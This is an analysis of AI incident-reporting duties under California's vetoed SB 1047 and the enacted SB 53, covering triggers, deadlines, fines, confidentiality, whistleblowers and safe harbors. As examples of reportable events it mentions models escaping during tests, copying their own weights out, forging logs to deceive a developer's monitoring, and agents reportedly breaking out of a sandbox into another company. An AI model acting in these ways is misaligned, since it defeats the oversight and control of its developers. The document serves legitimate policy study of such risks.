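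The bill's reporting clause covered models that a company used only internally. A developer would have had to report the theft of an unreleased model, or a model's escape during a safety test, if the event met the definition of an incident. By contrast, the annual statement of compliance was due only while a model was in commercial or public use or available for it, and the duty to assess a model's dangers began only when the developer wanted to use it for something beyond training and evaluation. The Philadelphia tip came from a company's own work with its model, not from a customer, so a rule limited to released products could have missed similar events.

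The bill was less clear about whether the duty applied to a model still in training. It defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a half-finished model may not have reached that number. But the bill also used "covered model" for a model whose training had not started, in listing what a developer had to do first. A court could have relied on that usage to apply the reporting duty to a half-finished model.

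The duties in section 22603 had one express exception. They did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. For example, a company running a model for the military under a secrecy clause might not have had to tell California about an incident involving that use. The exception did not cover other uses of the same model.

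### What the report had to contain

The bill did not say what the report had to contain, though it usually did so for other documents. The annual statement of compliance, for example, had to be signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and describe how the signing officer had checked compliance. The bill did not require an incident report to be signed, or to describe the cause, estimate the danger or explain what the company had done about it.

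A report presumably had to identify the incident, but a developer could have sent just two sentences, saying that someone appeared to have stolen the weights of a named model on or about April 30 and that the company was investigating. The Attorney General would then have known that something serious had happened, but not whether the thief could run the model or what the model could do.

The bill did not prescribe a form or a channel, so a telephone call might have been enough. The version Wiener introduced in February, available on CalMatters, required developers to report "in a manner prescribed by the Frontier Model Division", which could have created a standard form with questions about the cause and the danger. Amendments later removed both the Division and that wording.

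The bill also did not require developers to update a report. If a developer had reported on Wednesday and the forensics firm in the example had found on Thursday that the intruder got only a tenth of the weights, the developer could have left the report uncorrected. It would not have had to report worse news about the same theft either. If it had later found that a second model was stolen, however, it would have had to report that theft as a separate incident.

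Two other provisions would have partly filled the gap. A developer's safety and security protocol had to describe "in detail" how the company would meet its obligations under the law, including incident reporting. Each company would have written its own reporting procedure and published it with redactions, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked whether the company followed it. Developers also had to consider guidance from the Government Operations Agency and federal standards bodies, any of which could have recommended a format. Neither provision guaranteed that officials could compare reports from different companies to find weaknesses that several developers shared.

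The Attorney General could have asked follow-up questions and had general powers to subpoena records in an investigation. The bill also gave the office access on request to the unredacted protocol and audit report. The protocol would describe how the company was supposed to work, and the audit report would describe how it had worked up to the last audit, but neither would describe what went wrong on April 30. The next section covers whether the public could have obtained the incident report.

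### From the Frontier Model Division to the Attorney General

The Assembly committee's June amendments moved the Frontier Model Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, under the Board of Frontier Models. Wiener's August amendments abolished it. Calvin attributed its removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He wrote that the Division's three most important responsibilities had gone to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Notices of incidents went instead to the Attorney General's office, as MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* recorded at the time.

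The Division was to publish reports, issue guidance on emergencies and consult a committee that would advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency. Under the February version, it was also to set up confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing risk. After receiving a report of a theft at one company, the Division could have passed the news to the governor's advisers and, in some form, to the company's competitors. The final bill gave the Attorney General none of these duties.

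In return, California would have had a simpler arrangement under the final bill, with the Attorney General's office both receiving the reports and able to sue. The Division could only have advised the Attorney General about possible violations. The Attorney General's office already existed, so it could have taken a report on the first day the law was in force, while a new division would first have had to find staff and write its forms. The office would also have held the companies' published protocols and annual statements, so its lawyers could have checked incident reports against them.

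Making the Attorney General the recipient of reports probably made the bill better for enforcement but worse for emergency response, because the Attorney General's office is mainly a law office. In the first days after a theft, the useful questions are technical: what the model can do without its safeguards, what hardware the thief needs, and whether other developers have the same flaw. The office could have hired people to answer them, but the bill did not require it to. Developers are also likely to be less frank when they report to a potential opponent in court.

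### Where the 72 hours came from

The 72-hour limit was in the bill from the day Wiener introduced it, and the bill gave no reason for the number. The same limit was already common in rules on data breaches and cyberattacks. American defense contractors have had to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery since 2013. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, made the limit familiar to technology companies. Its Article 33 requires an organization to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

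In 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. The rule also allows 72 hours for reporting, but counts them from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that a major cyber incident has occurred. That duty depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and moved its target to May 2026. The federal duty was therefore not yet in force when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

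The February version of SB 1047 looks like a combination of these laws. It required developers to report "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a phrase from California's own data breach law, and in any event within 72 hours. Its reasonable-belief trigger resembles CIRCIA's. The final text lacks the phrase about expedient reporting, which legislators probably cut in the June 5 amendments, when they restated the deadline in a paragraph of its own. Under the final wording, a developer that had the whole story within an hour could have waited three days to tell the state, which the February wording would not have allowed.

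The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a later and closer comparison. Companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code sets four reporting deadlines based on the type of harm, and each runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes cases where someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own weights to an outside system.

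| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Knowledge, or facts that make belief reasonable | 72 hours | None required |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours where feasible, with reasons for any delay | Details may follow in stages |
| New York financial rule | The company's determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Continuing duty to update |
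| CIRCIA | The company's reasonable belief | 72 hours | Updates until the incident is resolved |
| EU code of practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Regular updates and a final report |

New York's trigger is the easiest on companies, because a bank that is still deciding whether an incident occurred has arguably not determined that one did. The GDPR is stricter in practice than the word "aware" suggests. European data protection authorities consider an organization aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they expect it to investigate promptly when it first suspects one. CIRCIA refers to what the company believes, whereas SB 1047 referred to the facts it had learned, so SB 1047 left companies the least room to avoid the deadline by not drawing an obvious conclusion.

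Of these laws, SB 1047 had the strictest rule for when the 72 hours began. It copied the other laws' three-day deadline but not their provisions for follow-up reports. Those provisions make the deadline workable, because the first report can be incomplete and the rest can come later.

### Whether three days was too short

A short deadline is most useful when an early warning lets other people protect themselves. If a thief steals model weights through a flaw in widely sold storage software, other developers can close the flaw within hours of hearing about it. In the example, the Attorney General would have had the report by May 8 under SB 1047. SB 53 later allowed 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Under SB 53, the same theft could have gone unreported until May 20 if it posed no such risk.

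A fixed deadline also makes it harder to delay reporting bad news. A company about to launch a product or raise money has a strong incentive to wait for more analysis, and its lawyers can defend the wait under a phrase like "without unreasonable delay". The companies covered by SB 1047 were also well placed to meet a short deadline, because a business that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model can afford a security team that works weekends.

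The objection is that three days is too little time to find out what happened. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic complained of overly short notice periods. The people who understand an incident best in its first days are also the people trying to contain it, and drafting a report with lawyers takes them away from that work. A company worried about missing the deadline might report every serious alert, and a law office without AI specialists would struggle to identify the important ones.

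This objection is stronger for model misbehavior than for theft of weights, which is a security breach, and companies already handle breaches under 72-hour rules. Misbehavior can be much harder to assess, because the developer may have to read thousands of records, rerun the model in similar situations and work out whether the behavior could lead to mass casualties. Three days is often not enough. The reasonable-belief trigger would have eased the problem somewhat, since the clock would not have started until the developer had grounds for connecting the behavior to a critical harm, but it would also have given the developer an argument for starting the clock late.

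A duty to update would have resolved most of the objection. If the bill had required a few known facts within 72 hours and a full account some weeks later, engineers could have kept containing the incident and the state would still have been warned. Under the bill as written, a developer would have had to choose between reporting quickly with little information and using all 72 hours to prepare a report that it might never have to correct.

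## Penalties, confidentiality and the incentive to report

A developer that hid an incident would have broken the law, but would not necessarily have faced SB 1047's large fines. Section 22606 of the California Legislature's final text let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but the main civil penalty applied only to violations on or after January 1, 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

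The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices. For any later violation, it was 30%. For a model that cost $100 million, roughly the cheapest the bill covered, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they were $100 million and $300 million. The bill did not make clear whether the calculation for a covered model made by fine-tuning included the original training. If it did not, a company that had spent $10 million on fine-tuning risked a penalty of about $1 million for a first violation.

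Fortune (2024) reported much smaller penalties, of $50,000 and then $100,000, but in the final text those sums applied to companies that ran large computing clusters. The bill set no daily fine for lateness, so a report that arrived a year late was apparently one violation, the same as one that arrived an hour late.

The bill tied fines to harm only late in its history. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June version, injunctions and damages required harm or an imminent threat, but the civil penalty had no such condition. Anthropic objected that the Attorney General could sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. The August amendments then tied the penalty to harm, which Calvin explained as a response to worries about "premature enforcement". The change was reasonable for duties such as testing, where people can disagree about how much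 is enough, but it suited the reporting duty badly because an early warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

### Whether silence alone could have led to a fine

A developer could be fined for failing to report only if that failure itself caused the harm or constituted the threat. In the hypothetical theft described earlier, an intruder copies the weights on April 30, 2026, and the report is due on May 8. The theft could not have triggered a fine for failing to report, because it happened eight days before the developer broke the reporting rule. If the thieves used the model in July to make a pathogen that killed people, the Attorney General would have had to show that a report in May would have changed the outcome. That would have been hard to prove, especially since the bill did not require the office to act on a report.

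The words "imminent risk or threat" offered an easier route, though their meaning is uncertain. If "imminent" describes only the risk, any threat to public safety would have been enough. Failing to report almost any reportable incident might then have qualified, since every such incident had by definition made a critical harm more likely. If "imminent" also describes the threat, the Attorney General would have had to show an immediate danger. The second reading is more natural and fits the purpose of the August amendments better. Under it, a developer would have qualified for failing to report that its escaped model was attacking hospital networks that could have disconnected in time. Failing to report the theft of weights that nobody had yet used probably would not have qualified.

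The other remedies in section 22606 did not expressly require harm. A court could have declared that the company had broken the law or ordered it to file the missing report, and a company that still did not file would have been in contempt of court. Calvin noted, however, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General could also have sought attorney's fees, as well as money damages if someone had suffered a loss. California's Civil Code allows punitive damages only for oppression, fraud or malice, so mainly companies that deliberately concealed an incident would have risked them.

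The bill also left other laws in force. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and failing to file a report might have counted as one. If a developer hid an incident that hurt nobody, this could have been the only fine available.

### Employees and auditors

Because the fines were so uncertain, much depended on whether employees would report violations. Under section 22607, a developer could not stop an employee from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the company was violating section 22603, which contained the reporting duty, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company was violating the section. The protection also applied to warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered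 by the bill and the company had broken no law.

"Employee" here included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. This breadth mattered because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's general whistleblower law leaves contractors out. A developer also had to provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share each complaint at least quarterly with officers and directors whom it did not implicate. A manager would therefore have had trouble hiding an incident from the board once someone reported it through the channel.

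LawAI notes that such rules in SB 53 have the useful side effect of giving a company a reason to tell employees when it has filed a report, because employees who do not know may go to the Attorney General to be safe. The same would have been true under SB 1047.

SB 1047 took its penalty for retaliation from the Labor Code, where the maximum is $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers that too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee's own lawsuit might have worried the company more. The bill also protected only what employees told the two state offices, so it added no protection for someone who went to a newspaper. The protection depended on the employee knowing both that an incident had occurred and that nobody had reported it. In a sensitive case, a dozen people might know both.

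From 2026, the yearly outside audit would have been a second check. The auditor had to assess compliance with all of section 22603 and list any violations, and could have compared the company's security records with the reports it had sent. But if the developer hid the theft in May and the auditor came the following March, the Attorney General would have learned of it ten months late, and an auditor could easily have missed an incident that nobody wrote down. The developer also chose and paid the auditor, although an auditor who knowingly misstated the findings risked a civil penalty.

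The bill also required a senior officer to sign the annual statement of compliance. The August 2024 amendments removed the requirement to sign under penalty of perjury, but Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied. So a company that hid an incident involving a model in public use would probably have later had to mislead its auditor and file a false or evasive statement. Executives who might have tolerated a missed deadline could well have refused to sign such a statement.

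### Whether the public could have read the reports

The California Public Records Act requires state agencies to release documents to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. SB 1047 exempted the safety protocols and audit reports that developers gave to the Attorney General, but it had no matching exemption for incident reports. The findings at the end of the bill, which the state constitution requires when a law limits public access, mention only protocols and audit reports.

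The lack of a confidentiality rule for incident reports may have been an accident. Legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division, along with its plan to publish anonymized reports, without adding such a rule. They did write one for whistleblower complaints, allowing the Attorney General to release them after removing confidential or dangerous details.

Without its own exemption, an incident report would have depended on the general ones in the Public Records Act:

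- Records of complaints to the Attorney General and of the office's investigations are exempt. The California Supreme Court held in *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001) that this covers inquiries into whether someone has broken or may break the law. A report that led to such an inquiry would probably have qualified, but a routine filing that the office merely stored might not have.
- Trade secrets are protected through the state's Evidence Code. This could have covered details of a model's design, but hardly the bare fact that someone had stolen it.
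- An agency may withhold any record if the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the interest in disclosure. The argument would have been strong for a description of an unrepaired security flaw and weaker once the developer had fixed it.

The Attorney General could therefore probably have kept the most dangerous details secret. A journalist who wanted the rest could have argued that legislators exempted two other kinds of document from disclosure and deliberately left out incident reports. The Legislature settled the matter in SB 53 by expressly exempting incident reports. Under SB 1047, a lawyer with 72 hours to approve a report could not have known who would read it, and would have had good reason to keep it short.

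### A report to the prosecutor

The bill did not limit the Attorney General's use of a report in a lawsuit against the company that sent it. Penalties would have gone into a special fund that pays for the office's own public-rights cases. The bill came closest to rewarding openness in its list of factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which included how well the developer had investigated and documented risks but did not mention reporting.

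News of an incident could also have revealed violations of the bill's other duties. If an intruder stole a model's weights because the developer's security was poor enough to break the bill's cybersecurity rule, the developer could have owed up to $10 million on a $100 million model, since stolen weights would probably count as stolen property. An honest report would have given the Attorney General evidence to start a case. If the developer didn't report the theft and the Attorney General found out anyway, the developer would have faced the same penalty. It would have owed an additional fine for not reporting only if its silence had caused harm or an imminent threat.

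On fines alone, then, silence would have been cheaper whenever a company had some chance of getting away with it. Even if a court always added the full $30 million for the silence, as a later violation, bringing the total to $40 million, silence would still have cost less on average as long as the chance of discovery was below one in four. This arithmetic assumes that the Attorney General always sues and wins the maximum, and it leaves out damages, lost customers and employees' moral objections to staying silent. Developers with good security would have had much less to fear from reporting a theft than those with the worst security, whose incidents the state most needed to hear about.

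The problem is wider than SB 1047. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they are just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. They found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They give the example of a voluntary system, which people stop using if they expect a fine. SB 1047's reporting duty was compulsory, but a company that can easily hide an incident has nearly as much choice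 in practice.

### How cybersecurity and aviation rules protect reporters

CIRCIA, the federal law on cyberattacks with the same 72-hour limit, deals with the conflict by protecting the report. The report is exempt from federal and state public records laws, and courts cannot admit it as evidence. Regulators generally cannot bring an enforcement action based on information obtained only through the report, and nobody can sue a company for having submitted it. Anyone who can prove the facts another way can still use them. If a company fails to report, it risks losing these protections, because the federal cybersecurity agency can subpoena the information and pass what it obtains to prosecutors and regulators.

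American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which is separate from the aviation regulator, has no power to punish them and removes their names. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting that he had flown into airspace a controller had told him to avoid, after another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. He reported it because the report went to neither the regulator nor an employer. According to a comparison by the AI company TinyFish, the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

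| | SB 1047 | CIRCIA | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recipient | Attorney General, who could sue | Federal cybersecurity agency | NASA, which cannot punish |
| Use against the reporter | No limit | Barred as evidence and largely barred in enforcement | Fines waived for inadvertent violations |
| Public access | Unclear | Exempt from public records laws | Reports published without names |

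NASA's system is voluntary, so it cannot show that protection works alongside a legal duty. European aviation is a better test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, cites a 2014 EU regulation that makes reporting compulsory but removes names and treats the person who reports non-punitively. The comparison with AI companies is still imperfect, because aviation rules mostly protect individuals, such as a pilot who misheard an instruction, whereas SB 1047 put the duty on a company that may have saved money by neglecting security.

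### The case for and against a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting promptly and fully. Several researchers want one for AI incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not.

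In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommended trying out safe harbors for candid, early reports. Kara observes that although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that their agents broke into. This is good evidence that the existing rules miss important events, but weaker evidence for safe harbors. The brief's main example is a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and a safe harbor would not have changed that.

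Opponents worry about giving up the threat of liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework in which the safety evaluator could not block a release, with liability for severe harms as the backstop and no blanket safe harbor. A company that can erase a fine by reporting a theft also has less reason to spend money on preventing thefts. Commenting on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the deal that pilots get. He argued that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar without a report, whereas an AI regulator relies on evidence that the companies volunteer.

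Flores is right about the difference, but it also supports the other side. If the state cannot discover an incident by itself, it gives up little by promising not to use a report, because it would have had no case without one. It gives up more when an employee or auditor would have exposed the incident anyway. Protection also cannot replace the duty to report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate serious cases.

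The objections apply mainly to a broad safe harbor that excuses the underlying failure. A narrower rule, close to CIRCIA's, would have suited SB 1047 better. It could have protected only the contents of a complete and timely report, left liability for actual harm unchanged, and added a fine for failing to report, whether or not harm occurred. Under such a rule, the developer could have admitted on May 8, after the April theft, that a single shared password had protected the weights. The Attorney General could still have sued over the password if an auditor or an employee had revealed it, but could not have based the case on the company's own admission.

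## California's SB 53: critical safety incidents and a 15-day deadline

California legislators took up incident reporting again in the summer of 2025, about nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of the working group he had convened, was published on June 17. It recommended that the state collect reports of "adverse events", a term drug regulators use for harm that follows a treatment. The group did not endorse any bill.

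Wiener already had a smaller AI bill in the Legislature, SB 53, which dealt with the CalCompute public computing cluster and whistleblowers at AI companies. On July 9 he announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), that the bill would also require the largest developers to report their most serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. His examples were weapons threats enabled by a model, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Eight days earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill.

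The July version was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It made any unauthorized access to a model's weights a reportable incident, whatever the risk, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. A developer would have had to report a contractor opening the folder that held the weights without permission, even if the contractor copied nothing. The committee's amendments added a 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, a yearly anonymized summary of the reports, and outside audits from 2030.

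The larger changes came on September 5. They altered the bill so much that the Assembly's rules required another committee hearing, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in a session transcribed by CalMatters. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and dated September 11, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Reports would now go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters, though the committee did not list this change among the concessions.

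Anthropic, which had complained about SB 1047's short deadline, supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. CalChamber and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the newest text. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

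### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The law requires every "frontier developer" to report, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, and unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum training cost. Some of the law's other duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

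The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

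A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

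| Event | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or opens the weights without permission | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| A model acts outside human control | Reportable if it was unrequested and raises that risk | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
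| A safety control fails | Reportable if the failure is critical and raises that risk | Not listed | Not listed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | No separate category | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Reportable if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

### Stolen weights

The two laws differ most on stolen weights. In the hypothetical theft of April 30, 2026, SB 1047 would have required a report by May 8. SB 53's 15-day deadline would fall on May 20, but it would apply only if the theft had already led to a death or injury. Otherwise, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until it did.

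Even then the developer might not know it had something to report. The thief runs the copy on his own machines, where the developer cannot see what he does with it. To discover the incident, the developer has to learn of the theft, the injury and the connection between them, and it would most likely hear about the injury and the connection from the police. By then the authorities would learn little from its report beyond where the model came from.

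The statute says "bodily injury", without "serious", so a small injury is enough. A theft that leads to one broken arm is reportable, but a foreign intelligence service's theft of the same model is not as long as the service keeps the copy in reserve, even though officials would much rather know about the second theft.

Opponents of the July wording had a reasonable objection, because a duty to report every unauthorized look at a folder would have produced many useless reports. A better fix was the test of increased risk that legislators used to narrow the deception clause. It would have excluded the curious contractor but still covered the theft of a dangerous model. For weights, legislators instead required an injury, which removes the early warning that made such reports useful.

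### Catastrophes and loss of control

The July version also counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", but the signed law does not. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of a bank's records without hurting anyone, the developer would have nothing to report, because the loss-of-control clause requires an injury and the damage is below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. SB 1047 set its threshold at $500 million and would also have covered incidents before any damage occurred, once the model's behavior had made a loss on that scale more likely.

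Cyberattacks directed by people mostly fall outside the definition too. Under the bill's July version, a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" was enough for a catastrophic risk. The signed law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control. If a gang closely supervised a model while it shut down a region's power grid, at a cost of $5 billion, the developer could argue that this was not a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have counted the same attack as a critical harm.

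Legislators lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, which covers some disasters that the July version left out. But they also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so a long series of small AI-run frauds no longer counts as a catastrophe, however large the total.

The word "foreseeable" may also exclude disasters that nobody could have predicted. Under a literal reading, such a disaster was never a catastrophic risk, so its occurrence is not the materialization of one. A court would probably find a way around that result. SB 1047 avoided the problem by including a category for other grave harms of comparable severity, but SB 53 has no such category.

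SB 53 also has no clause for failed controls. If a faulty update had disabled a model's filter against biological weapons, SB 1047 would have required the developer to report it. Under SB 53, the developer could repair the filter without telling anyone, unless the failure had led to a catastrophe.

### A model that deceives its developer

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. SB 1047 had no separate category for deception, though its clauses on unrequested behavior and failed controls would have covered the worst cases.

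The central example would be a model that forged the logs of its own actions so that its developer's monitoring software reported nothing unusual. The model need not succeed, since the clause covers the use of deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, whether or not the controls fail. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so the clause does not cover a model that lies to a customer or another company. It also does not cover a model that openly switches off its monitoring, because that involves no deception.

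The last condition, which legislators added after July, requires the behavior to happen in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This wording suits events that reveal a danger without adding to it. Such events fitted SB 1047's definition badly. For example, a failed attempt to deceive the developer can demonstrate a risk that was already there. But the word "materially" gives the developer, who makes the first judgment, room to call the attempt minor.

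The statute's exception for tests applies only to the clause on deceiving the developer, and it covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A model that injured someone during a test would still have caused a reportable incident. Some press accounts suggest a broader exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July 2026, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but that evaluation measured hacking ability.

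### When the 15 days and the 24 hours begin

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to Cal OES, five times as long as under SB 1047. The period may also start later, because SB 53 does not define discovery and omits SB 1047's second trigger, having facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident occurred. A developer that strongly suspects its model caused an injury, but is waiting for an engineer to confirm it, can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

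If the developer discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law leaves the choice of authority open, so a company could call the local police about a threatened attack, or a public safety agency about a danger to a hospital, instead of Cal OES. The developer apparently still owes Cal OES a report within 15 days, although the law makes the 15-day deadline "subject to" the 24-hour one and the committee's September summary presents them as alternatives.

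SB 53's 24-hour limit applies only to a "critical safety incident", and most such incidents require that someone has already been harmed. This narrows what looks like the bill's biggest improvement on the vetoed bill, which set a much looser limit of 72 hours. If the developer of the stolen model learned that the thieves planned to release a nerve agent the next morning, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule would not require a call to the police. Any responsible company would call anyway, and other laws might oblige it to. The rule works as intended where harm is under way, as when a runaway model has injured one patient and still controls the equipment treating others. It can also work for a deceptive model that has not hurt anyone.

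### What a report contains and who can read it

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 specifies what a report should contain. Cal OES's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The July version did not include the question about internal use. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but does not have to, so SB 53 leaves the same gap in follow-up as SB 1047. The law encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the 10^26 threshold.

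Members of the public can report incidents through the same system. This could matter when a model harms an outsider, who may notice before the developer does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and an outsider will often struggle to explain why an event meets a definition that depends on facts internal to the developer.

The exemption from the California Public Records Act keeps the reports from the public, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reporting section does not list other AI developers as recipients, and it gives Cal OES no procedure for warning them if a report describes a flaw that several companies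 share.

The section also does not stop the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it. Still, companies should be somewhat more candid when they report to an emergency office than when they report directly to the office that sues, and an emergency office is better placed to act on the reports.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers and the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. If only one incident occurred in a year and it involved several deaths, readers would have little doubt about whose model it was.

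### Federal rules as a substitute

A developer may be able to satisfy California by following a federal standard instead. Under the conditions reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal database, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that opts into it. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

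The federal standard does not have to require companies to send reports to California. A company could report its incidents only to the federal government, leaving Cal OES with nothing to review. Those incidents could also be missing from the yearly summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

The clause mattered little in practice when Newsom signed the law, but it may soon matter more. According to Hoefer, a new White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incident response. Neither step automatically replaces California's rule, because Cal OES would first have to compare the federal standard with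 its own and adopt a regulation.

### Fines

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation started at about $10 million for an ordinary covered model.

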